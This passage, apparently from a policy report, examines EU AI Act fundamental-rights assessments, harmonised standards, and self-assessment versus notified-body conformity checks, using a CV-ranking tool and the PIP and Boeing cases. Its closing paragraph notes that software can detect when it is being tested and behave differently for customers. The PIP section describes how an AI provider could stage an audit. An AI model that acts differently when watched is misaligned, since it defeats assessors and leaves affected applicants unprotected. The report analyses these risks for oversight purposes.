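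The list has no item on whether any harm to rights is justified. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) criticises the focus on risks of harm because deployers then assess the impact on rights only indirectly. The council could write that women with career gaps may rank lower, name an officer to handle complaints, and start using the tool. It would have completed every item without considering necessity as a court would. Discrimination law would still apply, but Article 27 itself doesn't expressly require the council to stop.

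The list also does not require the council to consider alternatives to the tool or consult applicants. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends that organisations examine alternatives and ways to withdraw before deploying a system, then track errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints during use. It also recommends giving worker representatives and affected communities enough information to check whether the safeguards work. Tracking outcomes would probably be the most valuable addition for the council, because after a year it would know how the tool had ranked men and women.

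Smuha and Yeung expect the duty to become a box-ticking exercise, partly because Article 27 provides for an automated tool to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner". But a simple questionnaire could help a small council that has no human rights lawyer, provided the questions require evidence, such as selection rates for each group, rather than general assurances.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) is more optimistic and sees the assessment as a move from reactive compliance to "anticipatory design". It describes proposals for grading interference with rights by severity, duration and reversibility. Losing one interview might count as moderate in severity, but it is hard to reverse once somebody else has the job. These grades would help an assessor set priorities without measuring a lost interview and a breach of privacy in the same unit.

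### What early trials have found

No one has yet had to complete an Article 27 assessment, because the high-risk duties for Annex III uses do not start until December 2027. The evidence so far comes from a pilot project and a set of interviews, and neither is encouraging.

The pilot tested a voluntary checklist from the EU's expert group on AI, which recommended a rights assessment in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Yeung was a member of the group and Smuha coordinated it until July of that year. They report that participants generally did not understand what such an assessment involved, and that most were "mystified" that they had to consider their system's effect on fundamental rights. They mention this only in a footnote and do not give the number of participants.

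For *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), researchers interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The 38 interviews covered five sensitive areas, including employment, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. FRA found that many people working with high-risk systems did not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. So few interviews can't show how common the problem is, but FRA reported it six years after the expert group's guidelines and more than a year after the AI Act became law.

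Both studies looked at whether people understand the task. Neither compared organisations that carried out assessments with similar ones that did not, so they provide no evidence on whether assessments reduce discrimination. The narrow scope of Article 27 could allow such a comparison. From 2028, researchers could compare selection rates in councils and private companies that use the same ranking tool, although these employers also differ in other ways.

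### What a rejected applicant can do

The Commission's 2021 proposal gave no rights to the people an AI system affects. The final Act gives them two modest ones, which Smuha and Yeung summarise. One of these, in Article 85, allows anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority may investigate, but this right does not entitle the complainant to compensation or a new decision.

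Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most Annex III uses. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A job applicant ranked nine-hundredth, for example, could learn that the employer relied on a ranking and that her career gap counted against her. National or EU law may make exceptions.

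She can't tell from an explanation of one decision how the tool treats women in general. A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as a national equality body, is better placed to find out. Under Article 77 it can request the documentation for a high-risk system, and if that doesn't establish whether there has been a breach, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. The woman could take her explanation to the equality body, which could then seek the error rates for men and women. If those rates suggested discrimination, she could use them in a claim against the employer under discrimination law, which, unlike Articles 85 and 86, can provide compensation.

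## Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The AI Act gives no figure for an acceptable difference between the ranking tool's error rates for men and women, so an equality body that obtains those rates still has to judge whether the difference is too large. Under the New Approach, such details belong in harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. By October 2026 the Commission had approved one such standard for the AI Act, and it covers how a provider manages its work, not how well its system performs.

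### How a standard gains legal effect

The European Commission described the process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It has five steps:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks one or more European standards bodies for standards on listed subjects. The bodies may refuse.
2. **Drafting.** A technical committee writes a draft. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies.
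3. **Enquiry and vote.** The national bodies collect public comments on the draft and normally hold a formal vote before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
4. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the standard against its request and against the articles of the Act that the standard is supposed to cover.
5. **Citation.** If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers.

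A standard has no legal effect under the Act until it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, even if companies can already buy it. Once cited, it has effect only for the requirements listed in an annex to the standard. If a standard on data covered the quality of records but not bias, a provider that followed it would still have to show by other means that it had dealt with bias. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament, but not an individual such as a job applicant, can object that a standard falls short, and the Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the reference.

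### Why companies follow voluntary standards

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity. Suppose the ranking tool's provider trains it on 20,000 CVs. Without a cited standard, the provider has to argue that these are "sufficiently representative", and an inspector may disagree. If a cited standard set out how to compare training data with likely applicants, and the provider followed it, the inspector would have to show that the data were still inadequate.

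The provider may still use its own method, but it must then design and defend that method at its own expense, and it learns whether the defence works only when an authority examines the tool. Few companies would take that risk to avoid buying a standard. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of September 2025, notes that following harmonised standards "can be the only way" to demonstrate compliance in practice. For some products, following these standards also lets the manufacturer avoid an outside assessment.

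### Three years of missed deadlines

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and how they fitted together.

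The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline, as they had the first. JTC 21's slides for national officials, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give a deadline one year later, which contradicts the request. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again.

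In its slides, JTC 21 attributes the delay to the novelty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. Wider participation, which critics of the process want, has therefore probably slowed it down.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional shortcut for delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If the enquiry on a draft has a positive result, they skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. This saves months but weakens the public consultation. For example, if an equality body found a serious flaw in the draft on bias, CEN and CENELEC might not correct it until companies had begun to rely on the first edition.

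EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives the date of its legal effect as 14 October 2026, almost three and a half years after the original request. The table combines that date with a July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authority, and with later catalogue entries for two of the drafts. In the table, "pr" marks a draft.

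| Subject | Article of the Act | Standard | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited, October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | German consultation closed, November 2026 |
| Data quality | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development, July 2026 |
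| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | prEN 18281 | In development, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Sent out for enquiry, May 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

The Commission also asked for a standard on robustness, but Luxembourg's list of major projects has no separate entry for one. The list's only European project on accuracy concerns computer vision, so it does not help a provider whose tool reads CVs. The closest match is an international draft, ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring how well AI systems classify and recommend. The Commission allows European standards to build on international ones only if they are compatible with the Act.

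The cybersecurity standard may come next, since iTeh Standards' catalogue page *prEN 18282* gives a publication date of 12 January 2027. The risk management standard matters more for the ranking tool. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, shows that the German consultation ended on 11 November 2026. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives 22 January 2026 as the end of the same stage for EN 18286, which took legal effect a little under nine months later. At that pace, the risk management standard would be usable in August 2027, leaving a provider that waited for it only four months to change its product before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools.

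### How the delay moved the law

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. They argued that the added costs of keeping the original date would have outweighed the benefits.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The rules could have started early if the standards were ready, and would have applied in December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products at the latest. Companies would not have known the exact date far in advance. A private committee would also have had some say in when a public law took effect, and some of its members work for companies that would benefit from a later start. Parliament and the Council instead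 fixed the start dates at December 2027 and August 2028. They also told the Commission to have standards, guidance or other support ready in time, but the rules will apply even if it doesn't.

The amended Article 40(2) also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together. A manufacturer of diagnostic software could then follow one combined standard instead of reconciling an AI standard with a medical one. The combined documents are supposed to build on AI standards that the Commission has already cited, and it has cited only one so far, so they may arrive too late for the first products. They will not help with the ranking tool, because no Annex I law covers it.

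### Testing the product or checking the process

Lift ropes suit a performance standard. A standard might require ropes to hold twelve times their working load. A laboratory would pull samples until they break, and a set of ropes that carries 1,000 kilograms in use would pass if it could hold 12,000. The result wouldn't depend on how the manufacturer designed the ropes or kept its records.

A process standard for the same ropes would require the manufacturer to list what could overload them, choose a safety margin, justify it in writing and test the ropes against it. A careful manufacturer might choose a margin of twelve, while another might choose four and write a good justification.

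The Commission's request is ambiguous about whether harmonised standards should be performance-based or process-based. Its preamble describes them as "performance-based", but its annex also allows process-based specifications. On accuracy, the Commission asks for standards that require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own metrics and levels. Standards for particular kinds of system may include suitable metrics and defined levels, but only "where justified".

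JTC 21 has taken a process approach to risk management. According to DIN's summary of the draft, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard doesn't specify acceptable levels. Article 9 of the Act doesn't specify them either, so the provider of the ranking tool must decide for itself how many wrongly denied interviews are too many.

### Whether the science can support pass marks

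The Commission's checklist for assessing standards requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Setting a pass mark also requires knowing how the test result relates to harm in real use. A standard for software that matches travellers to their passports can probably meet all these conditions, and two laboratories that test the software on the same photographs will get the same error rate.

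The ranking tool has trouble with reproducibility. If recruiters at two laboratories judge the same CVs and disagree on a share *d* of them, the tool's measured accuracy can differ between the laboratories by as much as *d*:

difference in measured accuracy ≤ *d*

If the two laboratories disagree on 150 of 1,000 CVs, *d* is 15%, and the same tool could score 93% in one laboratory and 82% in the other. With a pass mark of 90%, whether the provider could legally sell the tool would depend on which laboratory tested it. Using ten recruiters per CV would reduce the disagreement, but both laboratories would still be wrong in the same way if most of their recruiters distrusted career gaps.

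Some useful tests avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to judge who is suitable. A laboratory could write 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only by a two-year gap, run them through the tool, and count how often the version with the gap ranks lower. Another laboratory could repeat the test and get nearly the same result. The laboratories would have to keep the CVs secret, or providers would train their tools to pass. The test would expose the fault in the ranking tool, but it would miss applicants whose CVs also differ in other ways, such as women who returned to part-time work.

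The science already supports standard test methods for narrow tasks and for some properties of hiring tools. JTC 21 could require providers to run such tests and publish the results even if it set no pass mark. How much the law should let career gaps affect a hiring tool's output remains a policy question. General-purpose assistants, whose answers change with the prompt, are much harder to test this way.

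### What EN 18286 offers the provider of the ranking tool

EN 18286 is for any organisation that provides AI systems, whatever its sector, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. It sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the written procedures and responsibilities through which a company controls its work. The Commission asked for a standard that covers all of Article 17, so the article's own list gives a good idea of what the provider has to do and what remains open:

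| Subject | What the provider needs | What it must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Procedures for tests before, during and after development | Which tests to run, and which results are good enough |
| Data | Procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data | How many CVs from women with career gaps to include |
| Responsibility | A framework that makes managers and staff accountable | Whether to delay a release because of a known bias |
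| After release | Plans for monitoring the tool and reporting serious incidents | How large a change in the rankings calls for a correction |

Two providers could follow the standard equally well, even if one's tool wrongly denies interviews to 1 applicant in 200 and the other's to 1 in 20. Both would benefit from the presumption of conformity, but only for Article 17. They would still have to show in other ways that they met the requirements on risk, data, oversight and accuracy.

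The standard is still useful because, if the tool turns out to discriminate, an authority can ask for the test plan and find out who approved the release and what they knew. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a notice about the consumer organisation ANEC's part in the drafting, predicts stronger safeguards against unfair AI because the standard turns legal duties into processes that others can verify. Aviation authorities also rely on process rules for software, but they examine the manufacturer's work themselves, whereas the provider of a hiring tool checks its own work.

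The Commission rejected an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for Article 17. It found "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and in the purpose of the management system. Bias in the ranking tool, for example, is a small risk to the company if few rejected applicants discover it or sue, but a large risk to the applicants. DIN's summary of the European risk management draft expressly excludes risks to organisations themselves.

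### Private committees and public law

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees AI standards. Its case can be set out in steps:

1. Standards for the AI Act will have legal effects and will shape how the Act protects fundamental rights.
2. Rules of that kind should come from an open and balanced process.
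3. JTC 21 doesn't publish its members' affiliations, its minutes or its working papers, and a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting.
4. The Commission should therefore require openness and balance, as it does for its own expert groups.

Two judgments of the Court of Justice support the first two steps. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over crushed rock that had damaged a building, and the dispute depended on a harmonised standard for such material. The Court held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. It also described the Commission's supervision of standards bodies as "detailed monitoring".

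Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, most of them on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to read the law that applies to them. The Ombudsman noted in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court didn't decide whether this interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

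The Commission argues against releasing draft standards, saying that a draft has no legal effect and that publishing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also says that it supervises the process, since seven of its officials attend JTC 21's work as observers and it can refuse to cite a standard that falls short. CEN and CENELEC reply that anyone can comment during the enquiry, and that they have done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, for example through a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

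The two sides also disagree about who sits on the committee. The Commission has no official statistics, and the online platform it can consult shows only which national body appointed each expert. Instead, the Commission relies on a March 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The questionnaire is weak evidence of balance because its results are behind a login, an independent expert may have corporate clients, and a headcount doesn't show who writes the text. However, an association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies take part.

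The Commission rejects applying the rules for its expert groups to JTC 21 because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers, whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason to let providers take part, but it doesn't justify keeping members' employers secret. JTC 21 could publish every member's affiliation without losing anyone's expertise, unless some members would leave rather than be named.

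The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions.

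The Commission reviews standards critically, and it has rejected ISO/IEC 42001 and criticised the early drafts. But it maintains that it cannot interfere with technical content that meets the legal objectives. The complaint is therefore strongest for decisions like the choice between two measures of fairness, which looks technical but can decide which applicants get interviews. A process standard doesn't remove the problem, because when JTC 21 declines to set an acceptable level of risk, the provider sets it instead, and the provider is even less open than the committee and has more to gain.

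### Common specifications and the reform proposal

Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", if no suitable standard is likely soon and the standards bodies have refused a request, missed the deadline or delivered inadequate standards, including ones that neglect fundamental rights. Common specifications also give a presumption of conformity, but they are less voluntary than standards because a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least as good.

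Common specifications would answer part of the legitimacy objection, since a public institution would be responsible for the text and everyone could read it for free. They wouldn't make the technical questions easier, and the Commission would probably consult many of the same experts. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it had no plans to write any, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, which is quicker but gives providers no presumption of conformity.

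In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standard-setting in general. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the law would set clearer deadlines, clarify when common specifications may replace a late standard, and let companies use interim documents to support conformity until the full standard is finished. It would also strengthen the duties to involve small companies, civil society and academics, add transparency requirements, and create free online collections of standards developed under EU law.

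The Commission estimates that these changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. A four-year process starting with the first AI request would have ended in May 2027, nine months after the high-risk rules were originally due to start. The interim documents may therefore matter more for AI than the faster timetable, if Parliament and the Council adopt the law in time.

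## Conformity assessment by the provider or an outside body

Harmonised standards describe how a provider should work, and Article 43 of the AI Act determines who assesses each kind of high-risk system. The article requires an outside body for only a few kinds. For the applicant-ranking tool, the provider does the assessment itself.

### The routes in Article 43

The European Commission's *Article 43* page and the July 2026 amendments together give these routes:

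| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, including hiring | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, whichever the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| The same systems, if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use them | A market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
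| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

For biometric systems, the assessment route depends on which standards the Commission has cited. The only one cited so far covers quality management, not the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so a company that wanted to certify software for identifying faces in a crowd would need a notified body today. Once the Commission cites standards for those requirements, the company could apply them and assess itself.

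Legislators treated a complete standard as a substitute for an outside assessor. This makes sense where the standard sets the limit, as it might for lift ropes, but less sense where the provider chooses its own limit, because the same company then decides whether that limit has been met.

For products in Section A, the assessor follows the sector's usual procedure and adds the AI Act's requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) compares these procedures across the Annex I laws. All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessment bodies. They found that under some sector procedures, the assessor examines the product without auditing how the company manages its work. In their view, without such an audit, a single inspection is inconclusive for an AI system that keeps learning or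 whose workings nobody can follow.

The Commission's draft of the 2026 amendments would have added the audit but dropped the requirement to examine the AI system's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues objected that an assessor could then approve a company's procedures without looking at its AI. The European Parliament and Council required both the audit and the documentation review in the final text, along with later audits.

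Article 6(1) leaves another gap because it covers only products that need third-party assessment. Most custom-made medical devices don't need assessment by a notified body, even when a fault could kill the patient, so AI in them falls outside the high-risk class.

The Commission can move hiring tools and other Annex III systems to outside assessment without a new law. Article 43(6) requires it to consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

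### The ranking tool under internal control

The Act calls self-assessment "internal control". The provider of the ranking tool would go through five steps:

1. **Technical file.** It describes the tool's purpose and design, the training data, the oversight measures and the risk management. It includes test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign.
2. **Assessment.** It checks its own quality management system and examines the file against the Act's requirements.
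3. **Declaration.** A representative signs a declaration that the tool conforms and that the provider takes responsibility for this. Because the tool processes personal data, the declaration must also state that it complies with data-protection law.
4. **CE marking.** The provider puts the mark where users can easily find it, for instance on the tool's login screen.
5. **Registration.** It enters itself and the tool in the EU database before the tool goes on sale.

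The provider keeps the file and the declaration for ten years and sends them to an authority only on request. Smaller companies can use a simplified form for the file. The July amendments extended this option to firms with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

For the second step, *Annex VI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists three checks under internal control: the quality management system must meet Article 17, the technical file must show compliance with the high-risk requirements, and the actual development process and monitoring plan must match the file. The annex doesn't require the person who makes these checks to be independent of the team that built the tool, so in a small company one engineer could design the tests, run them and approve the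 results.

Suppose the provider decided in advance that the tool may wrongly deny an interview to up to 1 in 100 applicants, and its tests found that the tool did so for 1 in 200. The tool would pass and the file would accurately record both numbers, but nobody outside the company would have asked why 1 in 100 was acceptable.

An employer can tell from the CE mark whether an outside body assessed a system, because a notified body's identification number follows the letters "CE". The ranking tool's mark would have no number. A rejected applicant could also find the tool's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, the declaration and the instructions for use in the public database. The instructions should state how accurate the tool is, but the database doesn't include the test reports behind that figure.

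### What a notified body examines

If the provider sold face-identification software instead, it would apply to a notified body of its choice. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the body assesses the quality management system and reads the technical file. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own.

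The outside body gets access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking. If the training data fall short of the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the body audits the provider periodically and may retest the system during those audits.

Internal control has no equivalent of these later audits. The provider of the ranking tool must monitor it after release, but no outside body routinely checks that the provider does so. Jacobs and colleagues consider continued surveillance essential, because it takes time to see whether a company follows its own procedures and whether a changing system still complies.

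### The AI Office's part

Since July 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been responsible for assessing the high-risk systems under its supervision that require third-party assessment. The Office supervises two groups of systems: those whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The exceptions exclude Annex I products from the first group, so the Office's assessments in that group will mostly concern biometric systems.

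If a leading AI company built a ranking tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the company, but the company itself would still assess the tool.

The European Parliament and Council require the Commission to give the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, rather than to the Office. The provider pays the body directly, but the Commission can take the work away if the body performs badly. This reduces the usual conflict of interest, because the body has to satisfy the Commission to keep the work. The arrangement also suits an office with few staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers over the most capable models took effect.

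### Why let providers assess themselves

Self-assessment is cheaper and faster because the provider doesn't have to pay an assessor or wait for one. The provider of the ranking tool also knows things an outsider would need weeks to learn, such as why engineers removed a data source or which employers complained about odd rankings. It can test each version during development, while an assessor sees the tool only when the provider presents it.

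Outside assessment also becomes harder to staff as the number of systems grows. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 Annex III systems needed outside assessment and each took 40 working days. That would take 1,000 assessors a year, if each worked 200 days. They would need to understand both machine learning and discrimination law, and AI companies would be trying to hire many of the same people.

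Self-assessment also keeps responsibility with the provider, where it belongs. A provider that has signed its own declaration can't blame a certifier in court for missing a fault.

### Why bring in an outsider

A company that assesses its own tool has an incentive to pass it, because it loses sales if the tool fails. An outside assessor doesn't share that incentive. Team-NB (2025), the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, argues that a manufacturer's declaration is sometimes not sufficient, though its members are paid for assessments and so have an interest in saying this.

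Suppose a provider could save *S* by skipping its bias tests. If an authority has a probability *d* of discovering this and would impose a fine *F*, skipping the tests pays whenever:

*S* > *d* × *F*

The Act caps the fine for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and small companies face whichever amount is lower. A small provider with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000. If the tests cost €80,000 and an authority examines 1 tool in 100, the expected fine for skipping them is at most €6,000. The fine alone would deter this provider only if the chance of being fined exceeded about 13%. Honest managers will test anyway, and a company that doesn't also risks lawsuits, lost customers and an order to withdraw its product.

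A notified body that examined every tool would probably exceed that level easily. Examining one tool in six, picked at random, would take a sixth as many assessors. If an examination finds skipped tests 80% of the time, this would raise *d* to about 13%, and no provider could know in advance whether its tool would be picked.

A new Illinois law will require large frontier AI developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026.

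### The PIP implants

Outside assessment failed in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and its implant design, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel. PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial gel instead. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the auditors arrived. French health inspectors found the industrial gel in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

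Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice held that the directive then in force required notified bodies to visit unannounced, examine devices or inspect business records only when there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left it to national law whether a patient could claim damages. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

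The rule in *Schmitt* is weak because an auditor who investigates only after seeing evidence of fraud will seldom see any. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the devices. Annex VII of the AI Act gives notified bodies access to the provider's premises but does not mention unannounced visits. An AI provider could therefore prepare for an audit much as PIP did, for instance by showing the assessor a balanced set of CVs that it had never used for training. The assessor could guard against this by comparing the file with something the provider had no reason to falsify, such as storage records from the month of training.

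### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when the manufacturer does most of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration authorises employees of aircraft makers to approve much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor had given it a false reading.

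In an investigation published in 2020, the transport committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in development, and that key FAA officials did not know. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

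The main argument for self-assessment is that the maker knows its product best. Boeing's engineers did have the information that could have prevented the crashes, but it didn't reach anyone both able and willing to act on it. Flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on delegation, so the crashes don't prove that delegation always fails. They do suggest that a company's assessors need protection from commercial pressure and a regulator that knows enough to question them.

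The provider of the ranking tool has less supervision than Boeing had. No authority appoints its assessor, reviews the assessor's work before release or gives the assessor a separate reporting line. A provider could voluntarily let its assessor report directly to the board and block a release.

### A shortage of notified bodies

After the PIP scandal, the EU made medical device certification stricter, and every notified body had to apply for a new designation. By the end of March 2023 there were 39 notified bodies, according to Gesundheit Österreich (2026), the Austrian public health institute that surveys them. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new Medical Devices Regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU feared that hospitals would lose devices they needed, so in 2023 it gave manufacturers of older devices until the end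 of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, to move to the new rules.

AI could face the same problem. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported Team-NB's warning that a lack of assessors could "massively hinder" AI regulation. After the EU institutions agreed on the 2026 amendments, Team-NB still doubted that authorities could designate enough bodies in time for them to assess medical AI before the rules apply. It also expected the late standards to make assessments more complex.

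Designation also started late. The European Parliament and Council did not introduce the codes that now define what each body may assess until the July amendments. These codes include AIB 0201 for remote biometric identification and AIH 0401 for emerging technologies, including AI agents. Authorities therefore could not use the present system to designate any body before 27 July 2026.

Bodies that already certify products such as lifts or medical devices may assess the AI in those products if an authority has already checked their independence and expertise under the sector's law. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for Annex I products begin. Biometric systems are not covered by an older product law, and their rules begin on 2 December 2027, eight months before those for Annex I products.

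There are so few assessors that the Commission would find it hard to justify requiring outside assessment of every hiring tool soon, which is another argument for random selection.

### Evidence from medical AI

Medical software offers some direct evidence about both methods. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a model from the health-records company Epic that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using it widely, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not reviewed it. The researchers measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect model 100%. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, but the researchers found 63%. At the alert level they studied, the model missed two-thirds of the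 patients with sepsis.

Epic was not necessarily dishonest. A model often performs worse in a new hospital, where doctors keep records differently and treat different patients. But unlike the outside researchers, the company had little reason to look for a hospital where its model would do worse.

Regulators miss some problems too. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) examined AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the US market. Many recalls came soon after clearance, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and they were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation. The FDA clears most AI devices because they resemble an older device, often without requiring a trial on patients.

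The study can't show whether outside review is worthwhile, because it has no comparison group of similar devices that only their makers assessed. Recalls also reveal only the faults that somebody noticed and acted on. Still, the findings suggest that what a review examines matters at least as much as who carries it out. An independent assessor who reads a file without asking for evidence from real patients may miss the same errors as the manufacturer.

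### Checking documents and checking behaviour

An assessor can check a system's documents or test its behaviour. The documents show what the provider intended, which data it chose and who approved the release, but only a test shows what the system does. PIP's documents described an approved gel, but many of its implants contained industrial gel instead, and a laboratory could have discovered this by cutting one open.

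Under internal control, the assessment is mainly a check of documents and procedures, although the provider must already have tested the tool under Article 9. A notified body also starts with the file and has to run its own tests only if it finds the provider's tests inadequate. An assessor who read only the ranking tool's file might accept the provider's statement that it had "examined the data for bias" and miss the problem, which an afternoon of testing paired CVs with and without a gap would reveal.

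Neither check can replace the other. A test covers only the situations the tester thought of. If the documents showed that the provider took its training data from three employers in one city, the assessor would know to test the tool on applicants from elsewhere.

### When a product behaves differently under test

Product testing assumes that what the tester sees represents what the customer gets. For physical goods, the main worry is variation between copies, so inspectors test ropes taken at random from a production run. Copies of the ranking tool's model don't vary, because each is the same file, but software can sometimes detect that it is being tested and could then behave differently for customers.

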